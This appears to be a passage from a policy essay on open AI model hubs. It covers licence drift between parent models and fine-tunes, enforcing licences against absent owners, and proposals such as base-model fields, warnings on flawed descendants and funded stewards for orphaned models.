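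Special terms can also disappear as people build on one another's models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to change from restrictive or commercial to permissive or copyleft between a parent model and its fine-tunes. (A copyleft licence requires people to share derivatives on the same or compatible terms.) For example, models under the llama3 licence tend to be upstream of models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no naming rule. Someone who builds on a relabelled model may never learn that its ancestor had stricter terms.

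Some of these changes break the original licence, but others may be allowed, so the trend doesn't show how common violations are. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people's preference for open source is stronger than the pressure to comply with licences. The direction of the changes is surprising, since one might expect people who adapt a model to keep its restrictions or add their own.

### Enforcing a licence against an absent owner

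If the owner of a Llama derivative breaks the naming rule and then stops answering messages, Meta could claim copyright infringement, but Stalnaker and colleagues note that many questions remain about how copyright applies to generative AI. They also report that developers often give licence compliance low priority, partly because enforcement is limited.

Meta would first have to find the person behind the username, who might live in another country. A court could order that person to stop distributing the model or pay damages, but it could do little in practice to make them retrain it. None of the licence terms described here requires retraining. Users of the derivative are in an even weaker position, because permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 provide the model without any warranty.

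Asking the hub to remove the model would be easier than suing, but it wouldn't produce a corrected version either.

Apache 2.0 lets anyone correct an orphaned model and publish the result without asking the owner. The drift towards permissive licences therefore makes corrections easier, provided that the new licence is valid. Before publishing a repaired copy, a volunteer should check the licence of every known ancestor, since a model labelled Apache 2.0 may descend from one with stricter terms.

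### Proposals for owners, hubs and stewards

A hub could refuse to publish a model until its owner names the base model or states that there isn't one. This would take most owners less than a minute, and training software could often fill in the answer. But a compulsory field encourages false answers, since people who just want to finish an upload may enter whatever the form accepts. Nearly all the current entries seem to be correct, but owners filled them in voluntarily. Naming the wrong base model is worse than leaving the field blank, because warnings then go to the wrong people. The hub could reduce this problem by accepting "unknown" and checking a sample of entries against the weights.

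Users who see an end-of-life notice would know that nobody will act on a bug report. These notices seem to help on npm, but owners who lose interest may never post one. A hub could add a notice when an owner fails to answer a message, but many of the models it labelled this way would be finished and still work well. A factual statement such as "The owner has not replied since March 2025" would be fairer than calling the model "abandoned".

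The hub should ask each account this question about all its models together. Asking about each model separately would take owners about 25,000 hours a year, assuming two minutes for each of the 750,495 derivatives recorded in February 2026. TensorBlock could instead answer for all 4,947 of its models at once.

Lawmakers could also require large hubs to post a warning on every recorded descendant of a flawed model and contact the descendant's owner. The main objection is the number of false alarms. If half of the 11,186 recorded descendants of Mistral AI's model no longer had the flaw, about 5,600 would carry a false warning. People could also file false reports to damage a competitor.

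A narrower duty would avoid much of this harm. The hub would act only after the base model's developer or an independent tester had confirmed the flaw, and would publish a test with the warning. Owners could remove the warning by showing that their model passes. Orphaned models would keep it until somebody else tested them, which seems right because nobody maintains them. Smaller hubs might not be able to afford staff to handle disputes, so the duty should depend on a hub's size.

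The most ambitious proposal is to pay an organisation to maintain a large family tree of models. The organisation would keep copies of old base weights, publish corrections and repair the most widely used derivatives. Only 117 trees had more than 1,000 models in 2025, so a few organisations could cover most of the large ones.

It's less clear who should pay. Public funding would relieve companies of a cost they arguably ought to bear, since they profit from the base models or from products built on them. Companies might pay for a steward's assurance that a model is secure, but *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) reports that the EU still had no security attestation scheme for open-source software in September 2026.

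A steward would also have no right to change other people's repositories, so developers would have to switch their programs to the steward's copies. If thousands of programs switched, an attacker who took over the steward's account could reach all of them, as the new maintainer of event-stream reached that package's users.

### Balancing volunteers' burdens and users' interests

Users of a free model take a risk they often can't see. The volunteer who made it may have earned nothing from it and may no longer have the data or computing power to repair it. If the law made that volunteer responsible for repairs, the safest response would often be to delete the model. Deleting it would break the adapters built on it and make its other derivatives harder to correct. Such a law would also lead some people to stop publishing models.

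Asking volunteers for information is easier to justify. Naming the base model and saying whether anyone answers bug reports takes a few minutes, and both facts help users decide whether to rely on a model. A volunteer should be free to answer "I don't maintain this" and have no further duty.

Companies that earn money from a derivative are better able to pay for repairs, and the Cyber Resilience Act already makes them responsible for their own products. But their repairs may not reach anyone else. A manufacturer that fixes a vulnerability in a component must share the fix with the component's maintainer, which achieves little if the maintainer is no longer active.

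Lawmakers could require a company that repairs a model to publish the repaired version in a new repository when the maintainer doesn't respond and the licence allows it. Companies would object that this gives their work to competitors, and that publishing a fix can show attackers how to exploit the old version. Delaying publication by a few months would give other companies time to protect their products, but users who never hear about the new repository would remain exposed.
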